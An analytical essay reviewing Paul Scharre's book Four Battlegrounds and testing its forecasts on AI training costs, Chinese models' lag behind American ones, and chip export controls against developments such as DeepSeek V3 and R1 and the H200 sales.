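# Paul Scharre's Four Battlegrounds, tested against events since ChatGPT and DeepSeek

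## What did Four Battlegrounds claim, and how was it reviewed?

*Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is a book by the American defense analyst Paul Scharre about the rivalry between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). W. W. Norton published it on 28 February 2023. Scharre argues that data, computing power, talent and institutions will decide which country gains the most power from AI, and he recommends what the US government should do about each. In *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a WashU alumni profile, he said he intended the book as a "blueprint" for keeping the United States in the lead.

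Scharre was then a vice president of the Washington think tank CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, and also its director of studies. He had served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan before moving to the Pentagon, where, according to TIME, he led the working group that drafted the department's policy on autonomy. His first book, *Army of None* (2018), was about autonomous weapons. His second, *Four Battlegrounds*, has a wider subject. In *AI At War*, a review for the security site War on the Rocks, King (2023) called it a work of political economy and "a profound revision" of the earlier argument.

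Scharre wrote most of the book before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Publishers Weekly's *Four Battlegrounds* (2022), a trade review of the finished text, is dated 5 December. In October 2022, the Biden administration had greatly widened its export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The book reached readers less than five months after this change, which bears directly on its argument about chips.

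### Training, chips and national power

Systems like ChatGPT learn from data, whereas older software, such as an airliner's autopilot, follows rules that people wrote. Developers start with a neural network, a program containing a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train it, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from what it should be, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the answers are good. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. In an early 2023 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, Scharre said that models like ChatGPT need thousands of GPUs running for weeks. The industry calls both this computing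 power and the chips that supply it "compute."

The technical inputs to AI are usually listed as data, algorithms and compute. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, criticized policymakers for focusing on the first two and treating compute as a boring commodity. Scharre leaves algorithms off his own list because they are so hard to control. He told the interviewer that a lasting advantage has to come from data or hardware, and that a country then needs skilled people and capable organizations to make something useful out of them. His four battlegrounds are therefore data, compute, talent and institutions.

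Scharre treats them as sources of national power by analogy with industrialization, as he explained in *America Can Win the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 4 April 2023). In 1790 Europe, China and India each had roughly the same share of the world's manufacturing. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China six and India less than two, and the European powers had used their industrial lead to build armies and acquire colonies. Coal, steel and oil, which had hardly counted before, became measures of national strength. Scharre expects AI to change the measures again, though in the interview he called this a hypothesis.

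### The four battlegrounds

Scharre disagrees with the view, common at the time, that China would win on data because it has more people online and a government unconcerned with privacy. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the number of users a company has matters more than the number in its home country, noting that Facebook and YouTube each had over two billion users worldwide, while China's WeChat had 1.2 billion, and that Chinese firms other than TikTok had struggled to find customers abroad. The Communist Party spies on citizens as it pleases but restricts companies from doing the same, while the United States has no federal privacy law. Data also transfers poorly from one use to another. A large collection of Chinese faces, for example, does not help a system recognize other faces or fly a fighter jet.

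Reviewing the book for the Journal of Democracy in *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, Divya Siddarth (2023) summarized its position as quality over quantity. King read it in nearly the opposite way, listing China's 900 million internet users and its freedom from legal constraint among the advantages that Scharre warns about. Scharre's own statements support Siddarth's reading. Hoffman (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*, a review for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, reported that Scharre wants the armed forces to look beyond hardware and platforms and count data and algorithms as units of combat power.

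The American advantage is much clearer in compute. Very few companies can make the best chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, put the American designer Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent. The Taiwanese firm TSMC does about 90 percent of the most advanced manufacturing, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Scharre said China was importing more than $400 billion of chips a year and made none of the leading ones. The United States did not make them either, but the factories that did relied on American technology, which gives Washington a say over who may buy the chips.

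According to Siddarth, Scharre would use that leverage by supporting domestic production through the CHIPS Act, keeping China dependent on foreign chips through export controls agreed with allies, and guarding the key technology better against theft. In the interview he called the controls on chipmaking tools the "linchpin", because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together held 90 percent of the market for these tools. He had "some concerns" about the limits on the chips themselves.

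Siddarth found Scharre most forceful on the battleground of talent, and Hoffman reported that Scharre wants it higher among US priorities. Scharre said that most of the world's top AI researchers come from China but do not stay there. More than half of China's best computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and 90 percent of those who earned a doctorate stayed. With 330 million people to China's 1.4 billion, the United States can match China's talent only by recruiting from the whole world. He therefore recommends easier immigration for people with advanced degrees and, according to Publishers Weekly, more money for universities. He accepts that China runs over 200 programs to bring research home, some of it stolen, and wants better screening and more investigations. But he thinks cutting off the flow of Chinese students would be among the worst mistakes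 the United States could make.

The last of the four battlegrounds in Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) is institutions. CNAS's summary calls them "maybe the most critical" of the four because they put AI to use in the economy, in society and especially in the military. King defined the term as "tech companies", which is too narrow, since most of what reviewers report under this heading concerns the Pentagon. Scharre's favorite example is the aircraft carrier. Americans invented the airplane, but this gave them no meaningful advantage by the Second World War because every great power had airplanes. The American and Japanese navies worked out how to use them at sea, while Britain, which had the same technology, fell behind because of squabbles inside its own armed services.

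Scharre thinks the Pentagon of the 2020s resembles the British case more than it should. He told the Council on Foreign Relations about a startup that was early in applying deep learning to radar images. One of its first hires had to be a compliance officer, and it eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, which could afford the paperwork. *Book review*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, picked out another of his cases, a cloud-computing contract called JEDI that the Pentagon proposed in 2017 and canceled in 2021, after the supporters and opponents of Amazon had blocked each other. Scharre also describes successes such as Project Maven, which built software to identify people and vehicles in drone video. It gave companies 90 days to prove themselves and had a first working system within months. King adds that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, could issue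 contracts in 26 days. Scharre recommends making that kind of speed normal and opening the process to startups.

Scharre considers institutions the most important battleground, but on his account neither the United States nor China leads there. Asked for policy advice, he named hardware and talent as the two "huge" American advantages over China. He saw "very much a level playing field" in getting commercial AI into military hands.

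### The forecast

Scharre makes few predictions that later events could refute. *The Middle East's Four Battlegrounds*, a review for the Middle East Institute (Carchidi, 2023), quotes the clearest one, which is that "the cost of basic research continues to rise", yet "research breakthroughs quickly proliferate to actors with fewer resources". "The most capable actors" would have the best systems to themselves only briefly before others reproduced them, helped by open publication, better hardware and algorithms that need less computation.

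Carchidi considered this one of the book's more confident predictions, and thought he could already see it coming true in Falcon-40B, a language model from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi. The model topped a public ranking of open models in June 2023, although the institute had far less compute and talent than the leading American developers.

Scharre also considered other possible futures. AI might "peter out" or continue to mature. Research that uses huge amounts of compute might become a "strategic asset", and the American position in chips would then be a major advantage over Chinese firms. Or the research might become too expensive for private labs, and governments would have to pay for it.

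The forecast and the advice on compute are in tension. If results soon reach poorer actors anyway, withholding chips does little more than gain time. Scharre said in the same interview that without the hardware China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability" and that China was in many cases only a few months behind. Both can be true if each new generation of models needs more chips than the last, so that a follower can copy the previous generation cheaply but cannot produce the next one. How much the United States gains from such a lead depends on how long it lasts and what can be done with it in the meantime, and the forecast gives no estimate of either.

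### What the reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked *Four Battlegrounds*. Norton's page for the book quotes Thomas Ricks, in the New York Times Book Review, calling it "required reading", and Lawrence Freedman, in Foreign Affairs, calling Scharre "a thoughtful, knowledgeable, and capable guide". Bunker (2023), in *Book Review*, for the US Army War College, found it "readable, tightly structured" and suggested it to officers as after-hours reading on the political and military importance of AI. Publishers Weekly thought it more levelheaded than its alarmist rivals but warned that it is as much about US-China relations as about AI. Levenson (2024), in *A Review of Four Battlegrounds, Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, for Homeland Security Affairs, complained that the book, which has 35 short chapters, touches on many good points but stops before a specialist would learn much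 from them.

Accounts of the book disagreed on who Scharre thinks is winning. Kirkus Reviews' *Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reported an American lead that was "steadily deteriorating", the WashU profile reported parity, and Siddarth wrote that the United States was well placed to win in all four battlegrounds. Each view has some support in Scharre's interview, where his answer depends on the battleground.

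Siddarth also had the most substantial political objection. She argued that Scharre calls on democracies to "advance a positive agenda for AI governance" but does not supply one. He has a plan for connecting startups to the military, but much less on the handful of companies that own the most advanced models, on workers whose jobs AI may change, or on how citizens might have a say. Siddarth granted that he discusses bias in AI systems and technical standards agreed with allies. She suggested, among other things, an international body to track the effects of AI, modeled on the UN's climate panel. The closest Scharre comes to a reply is his argument that leadership comes first. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that being ahead helps a country set global norms, and that democracies must offer an alternative to China's model of surveillance. This explains why he wants the lead, but he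 leaves the alternative mostly undefined, so Siddarth's objection stands on that point.

Siddarth was less persuasive, though not wrong, about the words "arms race". Scharre avoids them, although an endorsement on Norton's page praises the book as a guide to "the emerging artificial intelligence arms race". Siddarth thought this choice did little to change what he was describing, since he still writes of a "race" to lead in AI and to control the future of global power. Nash, in *Land Power Library*, a review for the Australian Army's research center, reports Scharre's reason from page 72, which is that AI is not a weapon but a technology with uses in and out of war. Scharre told Foreign Policy much the same in March 2023, according to Iyengar (2023), in *Who's Winning the AI Race?*, when he preferred the Industrial Revolution to the space race as a comparison. He is right about the definition,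 but Siddarth was worried about behavior. She feared that rivals would react to each other and neglect governance, which a general-purpose technology can cause as well as a missile can. Scharre half concedes this when he warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which companies and countries deploy systems before testing them properly.

The LessWrong reviewer called the book thoughtful but also about the most frustrating of its kind, and asked why data, compute, talent and institutions are "battlegrounds" rather than "resources". Gregory Reichberg, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, took the term to mean the arenas in which countries compete by buying up data, making chips, attracting researchers and building institutions. The military metaphor suits talent and chips better than institutions. China loses a researcher who moves from Beijing to California and goes without the chips that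 Washington blocks, but it isn't fighting the Pentagon for control of the Pentagon's procurement rules.

Daniel Gross's *Comment on Scharre*, written after a 2024 conference of economists, in effect sided with "resources". Gross compared the framework to the "resource-based view" in business strategy, which explains a firm's success by what it owns and can do. He repeated the standard criticism of that view, that owning the parts is not enough because someone has to make them work together. Scharre can answer that his fourth battleground covers this. But Gross also thinks an AI-driven military would need a different architecture altogether, and that large organizations seldom rebuild themselves that way without a crisis, which is harder to answer.

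The LessWrong review's harshest charge is that the book's catalog of Chinese repression, about a quarter of its length by the reviewer's estimate, has no link the reviewer could see to the future of war except as an effort to push the United States into one. Scharre did supply a link when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that some 80 countries had bought Chinese policing and surveillance technology, and that he was most troubled by other governments adopting the laws and norms behind it. He proposes a competing model and continued admission of Chinese students, neither of which is a step toward war. The Foreign Affairs article advises Washington to "approach Beijing carefully". Hoffman, writing for a military readership, took the book's clearest message to be that the United States must not let fear of falling behind change how much risk it accepts in fielding unreliable systems.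 The LessWrong reviewer is more convincing in saying that Scharre chooses his contrasts to overstate the differences between the two countries, and a reader who already expects a war could take the surveillance chapters as a reason for it.

Reviewers also disagreed about Scharre's caution in predicting where the technology was going. Nash found it refreshing that Scharre described broad trends without predicting future wars in detail, while Carchidi, who otherwise admired the book, thought Scharre hedged too much.

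## Did AI grow costlier to develop while its results spread quickly?

About a year after *Four Battlegrounds* came out, Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) quantified the book's forecast that AI research would become more expensive while its results spread quickly. Training costs have since risen roughly as he projected, but Chinese developers caught up with American models sooner than he expected, largely because his figures assumed that nobody could get around export controls.

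The CNAS report relies on measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. It starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Epoch estimated that the final training run, which produced the released model, cost $50 million and took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic a chip performs. Scharre put the full cost, including earlier experiments, at around $100 million.

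### Rising training costs

The compute used to train the largest models was doubling every 7.0 months. Better chips accounted for some of this, since the performance that a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years, or 25.2 months. The rest came from spending more money. Scharre found the growth in cost by subtracting one rate from the other:

1/7.0 − 1/25.2 ≈ 1/9.7

Cost therefore doubles about every 9.7 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.3 to 13.5 months. That range matters more than any doubt about GPT-4's cost, because an error in the growth rate compounds, while an error in the starting cost changes every later figure by the same factor.

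Scharre then projected the trend in two ways. In the first, it continues at the same pace, and by the late 2020s a final training run costs tens of billions of dollars, which he took to be the most a private company could spend. In the second, the doubling time for cost lengthens by 1.5 months each year, a figure he calls arbitrary, and chips stop improving around 2031.

| Year | Cost, constant trend | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Cost, slowing growth | Compute relative to GPT-4 |
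|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 10× | $220 million | 9× |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 380× | $1.2 billion | 100× |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 13,000× | $4.3 billion | 900× |

Later estimates fit well with the claim that AI was growing costlier to develop. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that training costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, doubling every nine and a half months. They expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

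Scharre projected that in early 2024 a model's training compute would cross 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the Biden administration required companies to report to the government, but the first public model that Epoch put above that level was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimated that Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times GPT-4's total, and cost about $490 million. Scharre's projection with slowing growth gives about 22 times GPT-4's total and $410 million for 2025, while constant growth gives 35 times and $650 million. Grok 4 is closer to the slower projection, but one model is weak evidence.

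### The falling cost of a given result

Matching last year's best model gets cheaper because chips improve and because better algorithms need less compute to reach the same performance. Scharre assumed that the compute language models need for the same performance halves every 8.4 months. With chip price-performance doubling every 25.2 months, the cost of training halves every 6.3 months. At that rate it falls by a factor of 14 in two years, so performance that took a $50 million training run in 2022 would cost about $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026.

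Without better chips, the cost falls by a factor of only about seven over two years, to $7 million. This slower decline applies to what Scharre calls a hardware-restricted actor, a developer cut off from newer chips by export controls or otherwise. But such a developer also starts from a higher price. Scharre assumed that it could buy nothing newer than Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, so by 2022 it had missed two years of improvement and would have paid about $100 million for GPT-4's training run. By 2024, that would have fallen to about $14 million.

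In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and reported that the final training run had cost $5.6 million. That cost shocked many people, though it falls between the $4 million and $14 million figures Scharre had published nine months earlier.

The dollar figures are not quite comparable, because DeepSeek estimated its figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in its paper that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of chips. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost well over $1 billion.

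Comparing the models' training compute avoids relying on prices. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token (a word fragment) for each active parameter, a weight the model uses to process that token. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). That is between a sixth and a seventh of GPT-4's total, close to the sevenfold saving that Scharre's rate predicts over two years. V3 was also the better model, scoring 88.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 86.4 for the original GPT-4, so efficiency probably improved somewhat more than he assumed.

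### What DeepSeek did

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the first export rules. It calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which is a serious handicap when thousands of them work on one model. Much of the engineering described in DeepSeek's paper deals with this problem.

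V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides most of the network into many small parts, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. For each token, a routing step picks eight of 256 experts in a layer, and one more is always active. Leaked details suggest that GPT-4 had a similar design, though DeepSeek used smaller and more numerous experts than was usual. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced the traffic between machines, and scheduled the work so that chips could send data while calculating.

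DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit. These take half the memory and the chip multiplies them faster, but rounding errors can ruin a long training run. DeepSeek controlled the errors by scaling small blocks of numbers separately and keeping the sensitive steps at higher precision. It also used multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model has to store about earlier text and so makes the model cheaper to run.

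R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3's base model with further training in reasoning. Its model was OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had not published its method. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, and a simple program scores each one, for example by checking whether the final number is right. The training signal for answer *i*, with score *rᵢ*, is:

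(*rᵢ* − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Earlier methods usually trained a second large network to estimate how well the first was doing. Comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary, which saves a good deal of compute.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning with no human examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 percent to 71 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Its answers got longer during training, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It used the improved model to produce about 600,000 more worked solutions, trained on those together with general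 material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek put the cost of this added training at $294,000 in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

### How far behind were Chinese models?

Scharre expected hardware-restricted actors to trail the frontier by two to three years, a range that seems to come from his cost figures. By 2027, a developer limited to 2020 chips would have missed seven years of improvement and would pay about ten times as much as a leading American company for the same training run. To match the leader's spending, it would have to wait for better algorithms to cut the cost tenfold, which takes about 28 months if the cost halves every 8.4 months. In 2024 it would have paid nearly four times as much, which implies a wait of about 16 months. So even on Scharre's own assumptions, the lag should have started below two years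 and grown.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within about two points of it on MMLU in June 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 passed it that December, a lag of 15 to 21 months. Scharre's projections start the count in 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, and by that measure V3 was more than two years behind. The forecast was fairly close for GPT-4.

It was much too long for reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. DeepSeek's R1 followed four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full version. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, an investor's annual survey, Benaich (2026) judges that R1 surpassed o1. DeepSeek's own figures suggest the two were closer to a tie. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics exam against o1's 79.2, but 71.5 against 75.7 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

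A single test is a poor measure of how far one country's models lag behind another's, because a developer can do well on one test and badly on another. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale to compare models over time. On this scale, Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. American companies built every model at the frontier during that period.

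The size of the gap also depends on the kind of work. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, and the difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, so it has some interest in the result. But the pattern is plausible, since knowledge tests are less useful for comparing strong models once most of them score near the maximum.

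The lag was shorter than Scharre forecast mainly because he had assumed "maximally effective" controls. He described his cost figures as an upper bound and listed several ways around the rules, including smuggling and renting chips through cloud companies. He also noted that Nvidia had legally sold Chinese firms about 100,000 chips of the 800 series, the family DeepSeek used, before Washington banned them in October 2023. His summary is less careful, because he makes the two-to-three-year forecast conditional on algorithms remaining widely available without mentioning whether the controls work.

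This assumption has a large effect. The H800 is based on a chip from 2022, so by 2024 DeepSeek had missed two years of improvement instead of four. That cuts the cost penalty from nearly fourfold to twofold and the wait from about 16 months to about eight. The shorter wait is close to the average Epoch measured, but the match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores the H800's slower connections and the limited number of chips DeepSeek had.

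Chips cannot explain how quickly R1 appeared, however. Training for reasoning was a new technique in 2024, and nobody had yet spent much on it. When a training step costs a few hundred thousand dollars, paying two or even four times as much hardly matters. The disadvantage of paying more should grow as leading companies put more compute into this kind of training. Scharre also assumed that restricted developers would get algorithmic advances from others, but DeepSeek made some of its own and published them.

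Open release shortened the delay further. According to Scharre, an open equivalent of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, appeared after 35 months, one of GPT-3 after 14 and one of GPT-3.5 after only seven. Chinese companies could download such models instead of training their own, which he said was "negating the effectiveness of chip export controls". Some may also have trained their models on the outputs of American ones, known as distillation.

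### The compute needed to run models

Scharre's projections cover only training. He mentioned that a finished model could be improved by having it reason step by step or by linking several models together, but he did not estimate how much compute this would need. That has turned out to be a large omission, because a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can work for hours.

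*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news article about OpenAI, reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that rate, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported as the cost of V3's final training run would cover one researcher's agents for about eight months. The comparison is only a rough guide to where the money now goes, because these are the heaviest users and the price of an agent includes more than chips.

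The growth in running costs strengthens the book's case that compute matters. A company can copy a training method or download a finished model, but it still needs chips every time somebody uses it. A country short of chips might therefore build a model that matches the best American one on a benchmark, yet be unable to offer it to as many people or run as many agents. More efficient techniques, such as multi-head latent attention, can reduce this disadvantage. But a capability lag of seven months is a poor guide to how much work each country can get out of its models.

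### Did Scharre hedge too much?

Carchidi complains that Scharre was too cautious about where the technology was going. That is a fair criticism of the book, which offered several futures without saying how likely they were, but less fair of the 2024 report. Scharre says the report's projections "are not intended as predictions", but he gives dates, prices and confidence intervals that can be checked. His date for the 10²⁶ threshold was about a year too early, and he overestimated how long Chinese developers would need. He was close on the cost of training and on how quickly the cost of a given result would fall.

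Scharre remained cautious about what the models would be able to do. The report projects that effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms, could reach a million times GPT-4's level by the late 2020s or early 2030s. He expects "entirely new capabilities" but does not say which ones. The LessWrong reviewer had objected to similar caution in the book, arguing that Scharre described AI taking over one task after another yet would not extrapolate to AI replacing people at tasks it could not yet do.

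That criticism has held up better than Carchidi's. Scharre cited early studies suggesting that language models could automate a significant share of white-collar work, but called their economic value "highly uncertain". He also left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, although he cited work on it. Udinmwen reported that by November 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They still failed at 75 percent of complex coding jobs in inference, the running of finished models, and OpenAI said people remained central to the work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, found that the abilities relevant to such research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

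The omission affects Scharre's arithmetic as well as his account of what AI can do. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency would keep doubling every 8.4 months and that the improvements would be widely available. If the leading companies' own models start producing those improvements, efficiency could improve faster and the companies could keep more of the benefit. Followers would then fall further behind, even with the same chips as before.

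Scharre has since become more willing to extrapolate, at least about war. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) introduces his interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. In it he warns of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which AI replaces people in much of the military and fighting becomes too fast for them to follow. He compares the danger to stock market flash crashes, in which automated trades set one another off before anyone can step in. His paper "The AGI Moment", which CNAS published on 21 September 2026, opens with the claim that general-purpose AI continues to "march toward human-level performance", the kind of extrapolation the LessWrong reviewer had wanted. But he also writes in the opening lines that what the age of AI means "is not yet clear".

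## Was Scharre right to call the 2022 chip export controls a mistake?

Scharre's forecast of the capability lag assumed strict export controls, but he had earlier opposed an important part of them. In January 2023, a month before *Four Battlegrounds* came out, he argued in the Foreign Policy article *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* that the October 2022 rules were a mistake and would harm American security. The first version of the rules did work badly, though mainly because of a loophole. His larger claim, that the United States would do better to keep selling China chips, is harder to judge, but the evidence since then leans against it.

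### The case for keeping China dependent

Scharre's precedent was the US government's 2020 decision to cut Huawei off from advanced 5G chips, which crippled the Chinese telecommunications company's 5G business worldwide. The US could do this only because Huawei still depended on chips made with American technology. Scharre wanted to keep all of China dependent in the same way, and he set out the steps in *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China*, an April 2023 article for TIME.

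The ability to deny chips to China becomes more valuable as AI needs more computing power, and Scharre wrote that this value was "growing exponentially". The October 2022 controls used up the threat of denial at once, against a whole country instead of one company. He agreed that they would probably hold back the most advanced Chinese models. But they also gave foreign chip companies a reason to remove American technology from their products so they could keep selling to China, and gave Chinese data centers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers that Washington could not cut off. The controls would also cover more chips as the technology improved, because the performance limit was fixed.

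Scharre's alternative was to keep selling to Chinese commercial companies while refusing sales for military use or human rights abuses. The Biden administration had a different aim. In September 2022 its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

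This seems to contradict the book, which, Siddarth reports, recommends export controls agreed with allies. But those controls are meant to keep China dependent on foreign chips. Controls on chipmaking machines do that, because a country that cannot make advanced chips has to keep buying them. A ban on the chips themselves stops those purchases. This reading fits Scharre's remark to the Council on Foreign Relations that the controls on machines were the "linchpin".

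The other difference is the role of allies. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* pointed out in January 2023 that the United States had imposed the October rules alone, but Japan and the Netherlands soon agreed to restrict chipmaking machines as well. The two positions are still not fully consistent, since a ban on machines also pushes China to build its own. Scharre was betting that the machines are much harder to copy than the chips are to replace.

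### Scharre's later view

By 2024 Scharre was treating the controls as a way to delay Chinese developers, and his report that year found that even controls that worked perfectly would not stop them. In January 2025 he and two CNAS colleagues, Janet Egan and Vivek Chilukuri, told the incoming Trump administration in CNAS's *Promote and Protect America's AI Advantage* (2025) that chip controls were "important" but "cannot alone preserve America's edge". They thought China's shortage of the chips needed to train the most advanced models made it especially likely to steal finished models, and they wanted better security at American data centers. A month later, in the TIME article *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy*, Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri (2025) warned that China was also taking "covert actions to bypass export controls".

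Scharre's emphasis had clearly changed, but that doesn't mean he had changed his mind about 2022. He could think it was wrong to use up the leverage then and still think that, once it was gone, lifting the controls would only give China the chips. The reading list for *Biden's Big Bet to Control AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (2025), a CNAS podcast episode from the same January, still included the Foreign Policy article.

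### How the rules changed

The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* how Nvidia got around the rules. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new one for China. They did not know that Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia blew some of these fuses in the A100 to slow its connections to other chips, then sold it legally as the A800 with its processing power unchanged. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, needed some minor redesign.

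Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the administration did not ban the two chips until October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although this includes chips with little use in AI. China therefore had a year to stock up, knowing that Washington meant to cut it off. The rules gave China the incentive to become independent that Scharre had warned about, but did little to keep advanced chips out of its hands, which was supposed to make that risk worth taking. On this point, the 2022 rules were a mistake even by the standards of people who wanted strict controls.

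After the ban, Nvidia sold China a weaker chip, the H20. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim put the H20's computational performance at less than a sixth of the H100's, but noted that its fast memory made it well suited to running trained models. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

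In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let China buy the H200, which Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, judged about 30 percent more powerful than Huawei's best chip. A rule of 13 January 2026 allowed these sales case by case and capped exports of each chip at half the number sold in the United States. Egan and James Sanders, in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), calculated that China could buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, more than twice what they expected Chinese factories to produce that year. The US government also took a 25 percent cut. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which let the government collect this as an import tariff and possibly avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

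Beijing was slow to accept H200s. According to Egan and Sanders, Chinese customs reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and officials told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The next month Beijing admitted the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had an American license for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

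Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter, about as much as its total sales to China averaged per quarter in the year of the H800. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

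Chinese developers can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad. As Trump was approving the H200, prosecutors in Texas announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case involving $160 million in goods. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* thought the timing was unfortunate. Renting was often legal. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

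The Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send these chips to data centers anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to know how well it works.

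### What the controls did to Chinese AI

Critics saw DeepSeek as proof that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation": Chinese engineers could not simply add more chips, so they learned efficient training methods that richer American companies did not need. Once China could also make leading chips, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

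This view has some merit, since much of DeepSeek's engineering worked around the slow connections that the 2022 rules had imposed. But Lin and Heim replied that American companies also work constantly on efficiency, and can apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more chips. Scarcity also limits how many experiments a company can run. If having less compute produced better research, they argued, small startups would lead the field. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called "the embargo on high-end chips" his company's main constraint.

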